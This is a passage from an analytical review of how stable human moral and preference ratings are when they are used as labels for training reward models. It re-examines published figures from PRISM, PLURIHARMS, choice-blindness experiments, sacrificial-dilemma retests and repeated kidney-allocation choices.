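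The published table seems to mix figures from two sets of pairs. An appendix to their paper lists 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, instead of 683, and 55% of them differ by at least 15 points. A mean of 23.7 would be unremarkable for this larger set. In the main results, the median participant was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, which also fits the larger set.

The larger set is a poor measure of instability. Several models answered the same opening message, so pairs with matching prompts often contain different answers. A participant who scores a good answer 80 and a bad one 40 has not changed their mind. The share of inconsistent pairs also stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical, as one would expect if most of the differences came from the answers. So there is little support for the claim that a typical PRISM participant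 contradicts themselves on more than half of similar pairs.

### Similar prompts in PLURIHARMS

The 100 raters in PLURIHARMS never scored the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for prompts with similar meanings. They found seven pairs, which gave 673 observations. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of these, or 36%.

Most of the observations come from pairs whose two prompts ought to get different scores. In four of the seven pairs, which account for 392 observations, the researchers judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In one of these pairs, the first prompt is about how a school records and shares grades, and the second is about which personal details the school holds about its pupils. Raters who scored the second prompt much higher did what the researchers expected.

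The main text and the appendix define a consistent response to such pairs differently, and only the appendix's definition fits the reported totals. It requires a gap of more than 15 points in the expected direction. Of the 240 "inconsistent" observations, 106 (44%) meet this definition and so are correct by the researchers' own standard.

The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers judged that their prompts made the same request in different words:

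| Subject of the pair | Average scores | Raters whose scores differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find security flaws | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| All three | – | 16.7% |

Hardly anyone found the Goldman Sachs questions harmful, and excluding them raises the share of large differences to 23%. One rater gave 100 to one reactor prompt and 0 to the other, a difference that Ghafouri and colleagues attribute to surface wording.

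The paired prompts may be less equivalent than Li and colleagues assume. A single researcher judged their equivalence. Li and colleagues also allowed up to two of the eleven graded versions of each starting prompt into the final set, so the prompts in a similar pair may differ in harm on purpose. Raters as a group scored one reactor prompt 15 points higher than its partner. The higher-scored prompt mentions ignoring alarms, while its partner mentions maximising power output, so some raters may have pictured a saboteur in one case and a reckless engineer in the other.

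The security prompts had nearly equal average scores, so a shared view that one was worse can't explain the large differences between each rater's two scores. But nobody knows how much the same raters' scores would have changed on identical wording. If 16.7% of raters would also have moved by more than 30 points on an exact repeat, the wording had no effect. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, which would provide this comparison.

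They also found 31 observations in which a rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points lower. One rater gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. The researchers read such cases as non-attitudes. A slip with the slider would produce the same scores and is more likely in this case, since almost everyone has an opinion about torturing cats.

### Removing inconsistent raters

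The finding that removing inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of majority harm verdicts comes from a separate analysis, with another definition of inconsistency. Language models sorted the PLURIHARMS prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. Ghafouri and colleagues then calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally large random groups of that rater's scores

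A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as in a random set of prompts. The ratio does not measure test-retest reliability, because every prompt in a theme is different. A rater who gives 10 to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request for methods is making a sensible distinction, but this raises the rater's ratio.

Raters with lower ratios gave higher harm scores, with a correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters are more permissive. The top of the scale could produce much the same correlation. Dividing by the rater's own variance does correct for someone who scores every prompt near 100. It does not correct for a strict rater whose scores bunch near 100 only in the harmful themes. Suppose a strict and a lenient rater judge the same ten prompts, five of them about self-harm:

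| Rater | Scores for self-harm prompts | Scores for other prompts | Average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80, 95, 100, 100, 100 | 40, 50, 60, 70, 90 | 78.5 | 0.15 |
| Lenient | 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 16 | 1.18 |

These two raters never rank two prompts in opposite orders, and each might repeat their own scores exactly next month, but the strict one still looks far more consistent.

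The 18.6% figure is doubtful. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and took their majority verdict on each prompt, with 50 as the threshold for harm. The verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the half of raters with lower ratios, and on 11 when they drew only from the half with higher ratios. These counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure probably combines both filters. Removing half of the raters at random would also change some verdicts, but Ghafouri and colleagues do not report that comparison.

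They also state that filtering shifts the average harm score by 13.2 points, but that is the difference between the two halves. Removing one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

### Swapped choices

Wu also looked for unsettled preferences by running a hidden experiment on the 50 people who relabelled HH-RLHF pairs. For four of the 20 pairs each person compared, the next page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it, and asked them to explain why it was better.

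Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of theirs. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces, and 87% of swaps went undetected.

The explanations that participants wrote suggest that they had not always forgotten their choice:

| What the explanation described | Share of the 200 swaps |
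|---|---|
| The answer the participant had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The substituted answer | 21.0% |
| Neither answer specifically | 35.5% |
| The swap itself | 9.0% |

Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. They evidently noticed but kept quiet, perhaps because they trusted the page more than their memory.

Failing to notice a swap is different from failing a retest. A retest shows both answers again and asks for a new judgment, while a swap shows one answer and tests whether the participant notices that they chose the other. A rater who forgot which of two similar answers they had picked could miss the swap and still pick the same one whenever they saw both. Another rater could remember their choice and choose differently a week later. The swaps also did not affect the labels, because participants had made their choices before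 the page changed.

Choice blindness can still be evidence that people construct preferences. Wu cites experiments in which a swap changed which faces people later chose, and others in which it changed how they intended to vote. Firm preferences should be harder to change. Wu did not ask participants to choose again, and leaves test-retest stability to future work.

### Reversed labels and reward models

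Wu also tested how much damage unreliable labels would do by training reward models on HH-RLHF with some of its labels reversed at random. The average margin, which is the gap between the model's scores for the preferred and rejected answers, fell by half when 16.3% of labels were reversed for a small model and 32.6% for a larger one. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the preferred answer gets the higher score, fell much less. For the small model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

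The Bradley-Terry model predicts this pattern. Suppose raters choose answer A over answer B 95% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 2.94 between their scores. Reversing 16.3% of the labels at random lowers A's share to 80% (0.95 × 0.837 + 0.05 × 0.163), which corresponds to a margin of 1.41. The margin roughly halves, as it should when labels are less reliable, but A still has the higher score, and accuracy depends only on which score is higher.

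The small drop in accuracy understates the effect of reversing labels. Reversing half of the labels leaves no information in them, and the small model then lost 17.4 points and fell to chance level. A loss of 4.5 points is therefore about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. With 30% of labels reversed, the model also ranked 20% of test pairs in the opposite order to a model trained on the original labels.

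Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. As the labels got worse, the chosen answers improved less, according to the reward model trained on the original labels. But the corrupted models' own scores kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer who checked only those scores would have seen steady progress.

These experiments don't translate directly into a limit on non-attitudes. A rater who answers at random reverses only half of the labels they would otherwise have given, so reversing 16.3% to 32.6% of labels would take random answers on about 33% to 65% of pairs. HH-RLHF also contained an unknown amount of error before Wu's changes.

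Wu found that reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing them on the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Raters are least likely to have a settled preference on close pairs, but random answers there should do less damage than Wu's reversals. Reversing every label teaches a model the opposite of the recorded preferences, while random answers would favour neither side.

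### Conflict between a person's own values

A rater may also answer inconsistently because they hold several firm values that conflict. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model such a person as having a set of priorities, each with its own authority. Their main example is a rule for choosing which of two groups to save from a runaway trolley. Someone may want the rule to save as many people as possible and also to protect their family. If the choice is between their mother and 1,000 strangers, they may have no way to decide.

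The model adds up the weighted evidence for each option separately, as s⁺ for one and s⁻ for the other. It then uses two quantities:

total evidence = s⁺ + s⁻

lead = s⁺ − s⁻

A person is indifferent if the total is below some threshold. If the total is high enough but the lead is small in proportion to it, the person is in conflict. Suppose the threshold for the total is 0.10, and a clear preference needs a lead of at least 20% of the total:

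| Choice | s⁺ | s⁻ | Total | Lead | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's mother or 1,000 strangers | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| A plastic bag or an old sandwich | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Indifference |

A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two options' scores, so it treats someone torn between deep convictions and someone who doesn't care as both facing a close call. If they have to pick an option, both may pick almost at random. A retest would then show the same low agreement for both.

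Some priorities also depend on what happens in other cases. A person who wants harm spread fairly may spare one group in one question and a different group in a similar one later, so that the same people don't always lose. A developer who compares the two answers would record a reversal, even though the person followed the same principle both times.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the participant who gave the neutral answer about Kanye West scores of 87 and 54 applied whichever standard was salient at the time. But the participant may firmly value both neutrality and candour and be unable to rank them. In that case, giving the label less weight would discard information about two real values.

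A developer could test this by asking the participant to score neutrality and candour separately, on two occasions. If those scores stayed the same while the overall score changed, the participant probably had settled values in conflict. If both of those scores changed too, the participant probably had no settled view. Conflict is unlikely to explain the three scores given to "Hello".

Flanigan and Si support their argument with mathematical results and simulations. When they let simulated people report indecision, their learning method needed considerably fewer questions to learn those people's preferences accurately. The simulations can't show how many real raters are in conflict. Without a test like the one above, conflict could also explain almost any reversal after the fact.

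## Whether people give the same moral ratings when asked again

The three views predict different results when the same people judge the same items twice. If disagreement is error, some answers should change the second time, in no particular direction. If disagreement reflects different moral outlooks, most raters should repeat their own answers, including the unpopular ones. If many raters have no settled preference, answers should change often. Psychologists have run such retests mostly with short stories about killing one person to save several others.

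### Retests of sacrificial dilemmas

In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, Helzer and colleagues (2017) tested 122 adults in two sessions at least eight days apart. Participants read stories called sacrificial dilemmas and said whether each of five actions was morally appropriate. The researchers averaged each person's yes-or-no answers for each session. The two averages correlated at 0.66, so people who approved of more sacrifices than others in the first session usually did so again in the second. The researchers regard this as strong consistency.

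However, a participant's average can stay the same even when their individual ratings change, for example if they approve of one action and reject another, then do the opposite a week later. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, looked at each dilemma separately. They recruited participants online, nearly all of them British, and asked whether the person in each of six stories should act. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 labelled "neither". Six to eight days later, participants rated the same stories again, with the characters' names changed so that fewer people would recognise them. 288 people completed both waves and passed the attention checks.

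| Dilemma | Action that kills one person and saves others | Correlation | Any change | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Making noise to draw a shark towards one swimmer | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | Diverting poisonous gas into a room with one worker | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Footbridge | Pushing a man in front of a runaway railway car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | Killing a patient to use the organs | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
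| Expedition | Cutting a fellow hostage's throat | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | Smothering a crying baby so that soldiers don't find the group | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Average | | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

The average correlation happens to equal the one from Helzer and colleagues, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong call their result a replication. But the two correlations measure different things, because one uses each person's average over five answers and the other uses single answers, which are normally less steady.

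Participants rated the dilemmas a third time after another week, when 241 people remained in the sample. Between the second and third waves, the average correlation was 0.74, 43% of ratings changed and 12% reversed. The improvement didn't come from less consistent people dropping out. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), a master's thesis from the same project, gives figures between the first and second waves for these 241 people alone, and they are almost the same as for the full group (0.67, 48% and 14%). Participants may have remembered some of their earlier answers or formed firmer views through repetition.

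### Why a correlation of 0.66 allows one reversal in seven

Psychologists often treat a test-retest correlation of 0.70 as adequate, and 0.66 is close to that. It may seem odd that one answer in seven could still end up on the opposite side. Suppose that half of the participants rate a dilemma 2, the other half rate it 6, and 14% of each half switch to the other rating a week later. The correlation is then:

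1 − 2 × 0.14 = 0.72

The other 86% keep their exact ratings, which keeps the correlation above 0.70. In the real data, many people also shifted their ratings by a point or two without changing sides, which lowers the correlation further.

The reversals averaged 3.56 points on a scale that spans 6 points, so few of them can have been small shifts across the midpoint.

The correlation can also rank dilemmas misleadingly. Transplant had the second-lowest correlation but by far the fewest changes and reversals. Few people think a surgeon should kill a patient for the organs, so most participants probably gave it similar ratings, and a few large changes could then lower the correlation. Someone who chose items for a moral test by correlation would drop Transplant despite its stable ratings.

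### How the reversals were spread

Only 5% of participants gave all six dilemmas the same ratings in both of the first two waves, but 46% never reversed an answer. To help show where the instability came from, the table compares the number of reversals per person with two simple models that both produce a 14% reversal rate. In one, every participant has the same 14% chance of reversing each answer. In the other, 28% of participants pick a side at random every time, and so reverse half of their answers, while the rest never change sides.

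| Dilemmas reversed | Observed | Same chance for everyone | 28% always answer at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 40% | 72% |
| One | 33% | 40% | 3% |
| Two | 16% | 16% | 7% |
| Three | 4% | 3% | 9% |
| Four or more | 1% | under 1% | 10% |

The observed figures are close to the equal-chance model and far from the other model. So the instability didn't come mainly from a fixed group of people with no moral opinions, or from a few who never read the stories. The attention checks had removed many careless participants, including 68 of the 356 who returned for the second wave. Reversals would probably be more common in a labelling project without these checks.

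A milder form of the third view could still be true, since a person may have firm answers to five dilemmas and none to the sixth. If all reversals came from people answering at random when they had no firm answer, participants would have lacked a settled view on about 28% of the dilemmas they rated. The share would be lower if some reversals were slips by people with firm views, and higher if people without a settled view still leaned one way. Even so, most answers seem to have come from people who would pick the same side again.

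### Questionnaires and single answers

Rehren expected other moral judgments to be steadier than those about dilemmas, which are deliberately difficult, and compared the dilemmas with two questionnaires. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, people rate statements about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For example, they rate how strongly they agree that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person can do. The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire covers seven areas, including family, property and returning favours. Rehren calculated the retest figures in the last two rows from public data and took the others from earlier studies.

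| Questionnaire and study | People | Delay | What the researchers correlated | Range across moral areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Foundations, Graham and colleagues | 123 | 37 days | Scores averaged over statements | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| Moral Foundations, Curry and colleagues | 137 | One month | Scores averaged over statements | 0.46 to 0.75 |
| Morality-as-Cooperation, Curry and colleagues | 137 | One month | Scores averaged over statements | 0.66 to 0.87 |
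| Moral Foundations, Hatemi and colleagues | 127 | 2.5 years | Single statements | 0.68 to 0.73 |
| Moral Foundations, Hatemi and colleagues | 127 | One further year | Single statements | 0.73 to 0.83 |

An averaged score should be steadier than the answers that go into it. Suppose that answers to a statement about harm have a variance of 100. Of this, 30 comes from how much people care about harm in general, 30 from lasting reactions to that particular statement, and 40 from momentary influences such as mood or a misreading. The retest correlation for the single statement is (30 + 30) / 100 = 0.60. When a researcher averages three such statements, the general part remains 30, while the other two parts shrink to a third because they differ from statement to statement:

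(30 + 10) / (30 + 10 + 13.3) = 0.75

With six statements, the correlation rises to 0.84. Helzer and colleagues also report near-perfect consistency after aggregating people's decisions. Such aggregates are useful to a psychologist who wants to know whether someone generally cares about harm. But a reward model is trained on single labels, so a developer who cites a figure like 0.82 as the reliability of moral labels would overstate it.

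The published figures don't show this effect clearly because the samples differ so much. Ratings of single statements in the study by Hatemi and colleagues were more stable over 2.5 years than several averaged scores were over one month in the study by Curry and colleagues. This may be because people who stay in a panel for years answer more carefully than most.

Even in that steady sample, panel members reversed 13% to 20% of their answers over 2.5 years, depending on the moral area, and 10% to 15% over the following year. These rates are close to those for the dilemmas, so Rehren concludes that dilemmas are not unusually unstable. The delays make this conclusion shaky, because, as Rehren acknowledges, the panel members might have reversed far fewer answers if asked again after a week.

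Opinions also seem to last longer when people regard them as moral. Luttrell and Togans (2020), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, ran five studies on 19 topics, with delays from two days to two months. In the first, 454 students rated their attitude to alcohol twice, about two months apart, and said how much it reflected their core moral beliefs. Among students who saw the issue as more moral than most did, a one-point difference in the first rating predicted a 0.83-point difference in the second, compared with 0.67 points among those who saw it as less moral. The effect was small and varied by topic, but it supports the view that some moral answers express lasting commitments. It also suggests that a label's stability depends partly on whether the rater considers the question moral.

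### Whether people changed their minds for reasons

People may change their answer to a dilemma after thinking it over rather than through carelessness. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong looked for signs of such reasoned changes in three ways.

The odds of participants reversing an answer between the second and third waves were about five times as high if they had already reversed it between the first and second. If a good argument had changed their minds, they should still have accepted it a week later. But repeated reversals don't have to mean that participants were fickle. Someone with a firm view who slips only in the second wave reverses twice, because returning to their usual answer also counts as a reversal.

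Rehren's thesis also takes the direction of each change into account. Suppose that momentary influences add a variance of m to every rating, and that lasting changes of mind add a variance of c to the difference between two waves. An unusually high second rating makes the first change more positive and the next change more negative. The slope relating one change to the other is therefore:

slope = −m / (2m + c)

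The slope would be −0.5 if all changes were momentary and 0 if all were lasting. Rehren found −0.39 for the dilemmas, which implies that c is about 0.56m and that momentary influences produced about 78% of the variance in the changes. For the questionnaire statements, which people rated again after years, the slope was −0.32, which implies a momentary share of about 64%. It makes sense that more of the changes last when people have years to change their minds.

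Rehren concedes that participants who changed a rating and later changed it again may have had reasons both times. For example, someone might decide that five lives outweigh one, and a week later conclude that nobody may use a man's body to stop a railway car. It is easy to imagine one person doing this with one dilemma, but harder to believe that it explains most of the changes within two weeks.

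If reflection led people to change their answers, more reflective people should have changed theirs more often. Participants therefore completed a scale of open-minded thinking, a scale of how much they enjoy thinking hard, and a set of maths problems with tempting wrong answers. None of the three scores predicted how often ratings changed, but reversals were slightly more common among people who enjoyed thinking hard and slightly less common among those who did well on the maths problems.

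The scale for enjoyment of thinking had poor internal consistency (0.47), which makes that result hard to trust. The prediction itself is also questionable. Reflective people may be more willing to revise an answer, but they may also have less reason to because they had already thought about such questions before the study. These two tendencies could cancel out.

After the third wave, 46.5% of participants said they had thought about the dilemmas outside the study or discussed them with others, and 16.2% said this had changed their mind about at least one. That 16.2% made 18.8% of the reversals between the first two waves, so they reversed their answers about as often as everyone else.

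Self-reports could miss many reasoned changes, especially those based on brief reasoning, because people are often poor judges of why they changed an answer and the questions covered only thinking outside the survey. A participant who noticed a new consideration while rereading the story would have answered "no".

None of the three tests is strong alone, but all three show little sign that people changed their ratings through reasoning. Most of the changes look like momentary variation, as the error view predicts. They are equally consistent with people forming their preferences anew each time from whatever comes to mind.

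### Reconsidering similar cases

When people rate the same cases again, some of the changes follow a clear pattern. *Fallible but improvable* (2026), a conference abstract, describes an experiment in which 1,313 people judged five pairs of cases on a six-point scale. The two cases in each pair were morally equivalent, so a consistent person would rate them the same. In the first round, the two ratings differed in 62% of pairs. Participants then judged the cases again in one of three formats. The inconsistency score in the table is the sum of the rating differences across all five pairs and can range from 0 to 25.

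| Format of the second round | Inconsistent pairs that became closer | Inconsistent pairs that became equal | Average score, first and second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case at a time | 56% | 38% | 5.11, then 3.68 |
| Both cases on one screen | 68% | 52% | 5.10, then 2.98 |
| Both on one screen, after a question about the participant's own consistency | 66% | 51% | 5.26, then 2.82 |

The percentages overstate the improvement because they leave out pairs that were consistent at first and may have become inconsistent later. The scores include every pair and still fell in all three groups, so people became more consistent even when they saw the cases separately. Showing the cases together helped significantly more. The question about their own consistency added no statistically significant benefit. People may be bad at answering it. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others'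 moral judgments than their own?* (Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which participants were more likely to recognise inconsistency in other people's judgments than in their own.

Some participants may have given the two equivalent cases equal ratings because they appeared on one screen, without thinking about either again. To use the finding, a developer would have to show raters their labels for similar prompts side by side and let them revise. Comparing two answers to one prompt is not enough, because a rater could do that carefully and still treat the next, morally equivalent prompt differently.

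People can also change their answers on principle. In *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, Faiciuc (2025) gave 179 people the footbridge dilemma repeatedly, raising and lowering the number of lives saved. Most gave consistent answers, but 24.6% either switched at some threshold or answered differently depending on the order of the numbers. Switching at a threshold is coherent, since a person may think it wrong to kill one to save five but right to kill one to save a thousand. But if someone answers differently for the same number when the numbers are falling than when they are rising, the order of the questions has affected the judgment.

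### What unstable judgments imply for moral theory

Moral philosophers often test a theory against judgments about particular cases, which W. D. Ross called the "data of ethics". Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that unstable judgments are weak data. Opposite judgments about the same act in the same circumstances can't both be correct. If someone makes both a week apart, with no reason for the change and nothing else to show which is right, they have no good grounds for trusting either.

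Rehren extends the argument to people whose judgments are stable. If 20 of the 100 thermometers in a box are inaccurate, someone who takes one out at random shouldn't trust its reading without checking it, even if that thermometer is accurate. Similarly, if enough moral judgments are unreliable, people need independent support before they trust any of them. This would be a serious problem for moral intuitionism, the theory that people can know some moral claims without inferring them from anything else.

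Some philosophers reply that the error rate is tolerable. Rehren cites Demaree-Cotton, who might accept being wrong about 20% of the time, and answers that moral mistakes can lead to bad laws and even war. When someone reverses a judgment, at least one of the two judgments must be wrong, so a 14% reversal rate shows only that at least 7% of the judgments were wrong. The true error rate could be much higher, because people can repeat a mistaken judgment every week.

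Another reply, from *Fallible but improvable*, is that flawed first responses are not enough reason to dismiss moral judgments, because people improve them when they can reconsider. Philosophers who test theories against cases usually want considered judgments anyway, and they can give less weight to cases like Gas, where people often change sides, than to cases like Transplant. This is a reasonable defence of using judgments as data, provided that becoming more consistent also brings people closer to the truth. It helps intuitionists less, because they hold that some moral judgments need no support from inference, and someone who trusts a judgment because it survived several rounds of checking has inferred that it is reliable.

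## Whether people make the same moral choice between two options when asked again

In the dilemma retests, people rated a single act, but most preference labels record a choice between two options. People may approach the two tasks differently. Boerstler and colleagues cite brain research in which choosing between two actions involved different mental processes from choosing between acting and doing nothing. They therefore tested repeated choices between two fictional patients who both need the only available kidney.

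### Kidney choices repeated over two weeks

Participants completed up to ten sessions of 60 questions each in two weeks. Most pairs of patients were random, but six pairs appeared in every session, once in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered their features to make the repeats harder to recognise. They designed three of the six pairs to be easy and three to divide people.

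| Repeated pair | Choices for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Study One, three easy pairs | 99.0% to 99.5% | 98.9% to 99.5% |
| Study One, first hard pair | 92.0% | 95.3% |
| Study One, second hard pair | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| Study One, third hard pair | 59.0% | 89.7% |
| Study Two, three easy pairs | 99.2% to 99.7% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Study Two, first hard pair | 63.2% | 85.8% |
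| Study Two, second hard pair | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Study Two, third hard pair | 71.9% | 87.9% |

Participants almost never changed their answers on the easy pairs. On the four pairs that divided people, they made their usual choice 86% to 90% of the time. The paper's abstract reports instability of about 10% to 18% on controversial pairs, but the upper figure doesn't match the tables, which give instability (100% minus stability) of 10.3% for the divisive pair in Study One and 12.1% to 14.2% for the three in Study Two.

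Instability understates how often two answers differ, so these figures are not directly comparable to the 14% reversal rate for dilemma ratings, even though they look similar. Someone who picks patient A 86% of the time gives different answers on two occasions 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Many participants never changed their answers, so the overall mismatch rate for Study Two's divisive pairs works out lower, at about one in five. That is still higher than the rate for the dilemmas, but the dilemma scale had a neutral midpoint that let people avoid taking sides.

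Participants varied widely in how consistently they chose. On each divisive pair in Study Two, between 27% and 42% of participants made the same choice every time, while about 15% had a stability below 70%. These shares are approximate because the published counts add up to 55 people instead of 52. A participant who tossed a coin at all 20 presentations would have an average stability of about 59% and would usually stay below 70%, so perhaps one participant in six was close to guessing on any given divisive pair. The second hard pair split almost evenly, as it would have if everyone had guessed, but its average stability was 86% instead of about 59%.

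Misclicks probably explain few of the changes. In Study Two, participants saw a confirmation window after each choice and went back in fewer than 2% of trials.

### A larger sample and the people who left

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Each patient had eight features, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. In two of these pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. The other pairs were more even, with two or four features favouring each patient.

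Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, average instability ranged from 6% to 20%, and it was lowest on the pairs where seven features pointed the same way. These participants saw each repeated pair six to ten times. Choosing by coin toss that many times would produce an instability of only 34% to 38%, so the 20% average was more than half of what guessing would produce.

Both projects lost many participants. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for Study One and 82 for Study Two, and analysed the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues started with 1,410 people, of whom 1,227 passed the attention checks and 132 completed all five sessions. People who leave a repetitive survey may care less about the questions than those who stay. If so, the published figures overstate how stable an ordinary group of raters would be.

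The researchers could partly check whether dropout skewed the sample, because anyone who finished a single session of the larger study had judged each repeated pair twice. If those who later dropped out contradicted themselves within that session more often than those who stayed, the remaining sample was unusually consistent.

### Haste, complexity and close calls

Boerstler and colleagues tested three possible causes of instability. If haste were the cause, slower answers should be steadier. Average stability in Study Two was 93.1% across all answers to the repeated pairs and 92.1% across those that took at least nine seconds. This comparison is weak because the slow answers belong to both groups, but a second one points the same way. On the divisive pairs, participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice:

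| Divisive pair in Study Two | Average time for usual choice | Average time for other choice |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10.0 seconds | 11.4 seconds |
| Second | 9.1 seconds | 13.7 seconds |
| Third | 9.1 seconds | 12.4 seconds |

A slow answer can come from distraction as well as thought, but people who click through a survey carelessly tend to answer quickly.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) suggests that a developer could base a rater's contract on how often the rater repeats earlier labels, since a fully committed rater should be consistent over time. That assumption holds almost perfectly for the easy kidney pairs, but on the divisive pairs the developer might penalise people for struggling with a hard question. Monitoring raters with easy items would be safer, because a changed answer on those is much stronger evidence of carelessness.

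The second possible cause was complexity, since people may lose track when patients differ in many ways at once. In one easy pair and all three divisive pairs, the patients differed in all five features, yet stability was 99.0% on the easy pair and at most 87.9% on the divisive ones. Every pair had between three and five differences, so the test can't rule out an effect of much longer descriptions.

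The third explanation, that people change their answers on close calls, had the most support. The researchers used each participant's own feature weights to score the patients, and treated a small gap between two scores as a close call. On the divisive pairs, participants with larger gaps gave more stable answers, with a correlation of 0.43.

Part of that correlation may be circular. The researchers estimated the weights from all of a participant's choices, including the repeated ones, so contradictory answers to a pair would themselves pull its two scores together. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating the weights only from pairs that did not repeat, and they also found lower stability on pairs with closer scores. Their measure has a different weakness, because people who often guess have smaller estimated weights, which makes every pair look close for them.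 Their analysis allowed for overall differences between participants, which should remove some of this effect.

Raters change their answers more often on difficult pairs. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that random noise would also produce this pattern, so it does not establish the researchers' conclusion that instability is more than noise. A developer can use difficulty to predict where answers will change, but not to determine whether a rater has reconsidered anything.

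Some participants may also have been indifferent. Someone who thinks two patients are equally deserving can choose a different one each time without changing their principles. *Indecision Modeling* (2020) uses similar kidney questions to study indecision, whereas earlier research recorded only strict preferences. A tie option would help a developer recognise indifference, although Boerstler and colleagues point out that the outcome would still matter to the two patients.

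### Choices between chatbot answers

A small retest from October 2026 compares raters' repeated choices between chatbot answers with their own reports of how close the two answers were. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examines whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT histories and compared an answer that drew on their personal information with one that didn't. They could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or the two as about the same. For the retest, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

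| First answer | Same answer preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

The pattern fits the kidney results, since people repeated strong preferences more often than weak ones. But the sample was only 75 choices from ten people. The overall figure would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points if all the choices were independent, and the true margin is probably wider because each person made several of them. The 15-point difference between strong and weak preferences could easily be due to chance.

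A changed label may also be a move to "about the same" rather than a reversal. Each of the 75 first answers favoured one option, so such a move apparently counts as a failure to repeat the choice. In the main dataset, participants marked 18% of pairs as ties. Someone who answered at random with that share of ties would repeat a choice 41% of the time, compared with 50% if ties weren't allowed.

If ties play no role, raters who agree with themselves 73.9% of the time make their usual choice about 85% of the time, and a model that always predicted that choice would also be right about 85% of the time. The reward model's 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences would then be well below the limit of what anyone could predict, though the researchers compare it with the 73.9% self-agreement as if it were near that limit.

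The only moral content in this material was any concerns participants had about the use of their personal information. There appears to be no published study in which raters repeated their choices between ethically loaded chatbot answers after a planned delay. Ghafouri and colleagues note that people rarely rate the same output twice in widely used RLHF datasets. The identical repeats they used from PRISM are the closest substitute, but they arose by accident. The kidney studies are therefore better evidence about repeated moral choices, although tables of patient features are much simpler to compare than long answers.

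### Whether people changed how they decide

A person may make the same choices in six repeated comparisons and still judge other patients differently from one session to the next. To look for such shifts, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session. They used the models to predict choices for every possible pair of patients, 5.76 million pairs in Study Two, and counted how often each participant's predicted choices matched across sessions.

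Two models would differ somewhat even for a perfectly consistent person, because about 60 answers are too few to determine exactly how that person decides. The researchers estimated this difference by applying a fixed rule to the pairs that participants had seen. In Study Two, the rule was to give the kidney to whoever had waited longer, with ties broken by elderly dependents, then years gained, then obesity, then working hours.

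| Models compared | Study One: matching predictions | Study Two: matching predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Same participant, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |
| Different participants, all their sessions combined | 75.2% | 73.4% |

Participants fell 7 to 9 percentage points short of the fixed rule, which the researchers interpreted as evidence that people change their decision-making model between sessions. But the rule was always applied correctly, so the gap would also appear if people kept the same values and sometimes misapplied them. The rule is also unusually easy to learn. Waiting time had four possible values in Study Two, so it alone decided about three quarters of the random pairs. A better comparison would use a rule that combines several features, with random errors added at the same rate as real participants make them.

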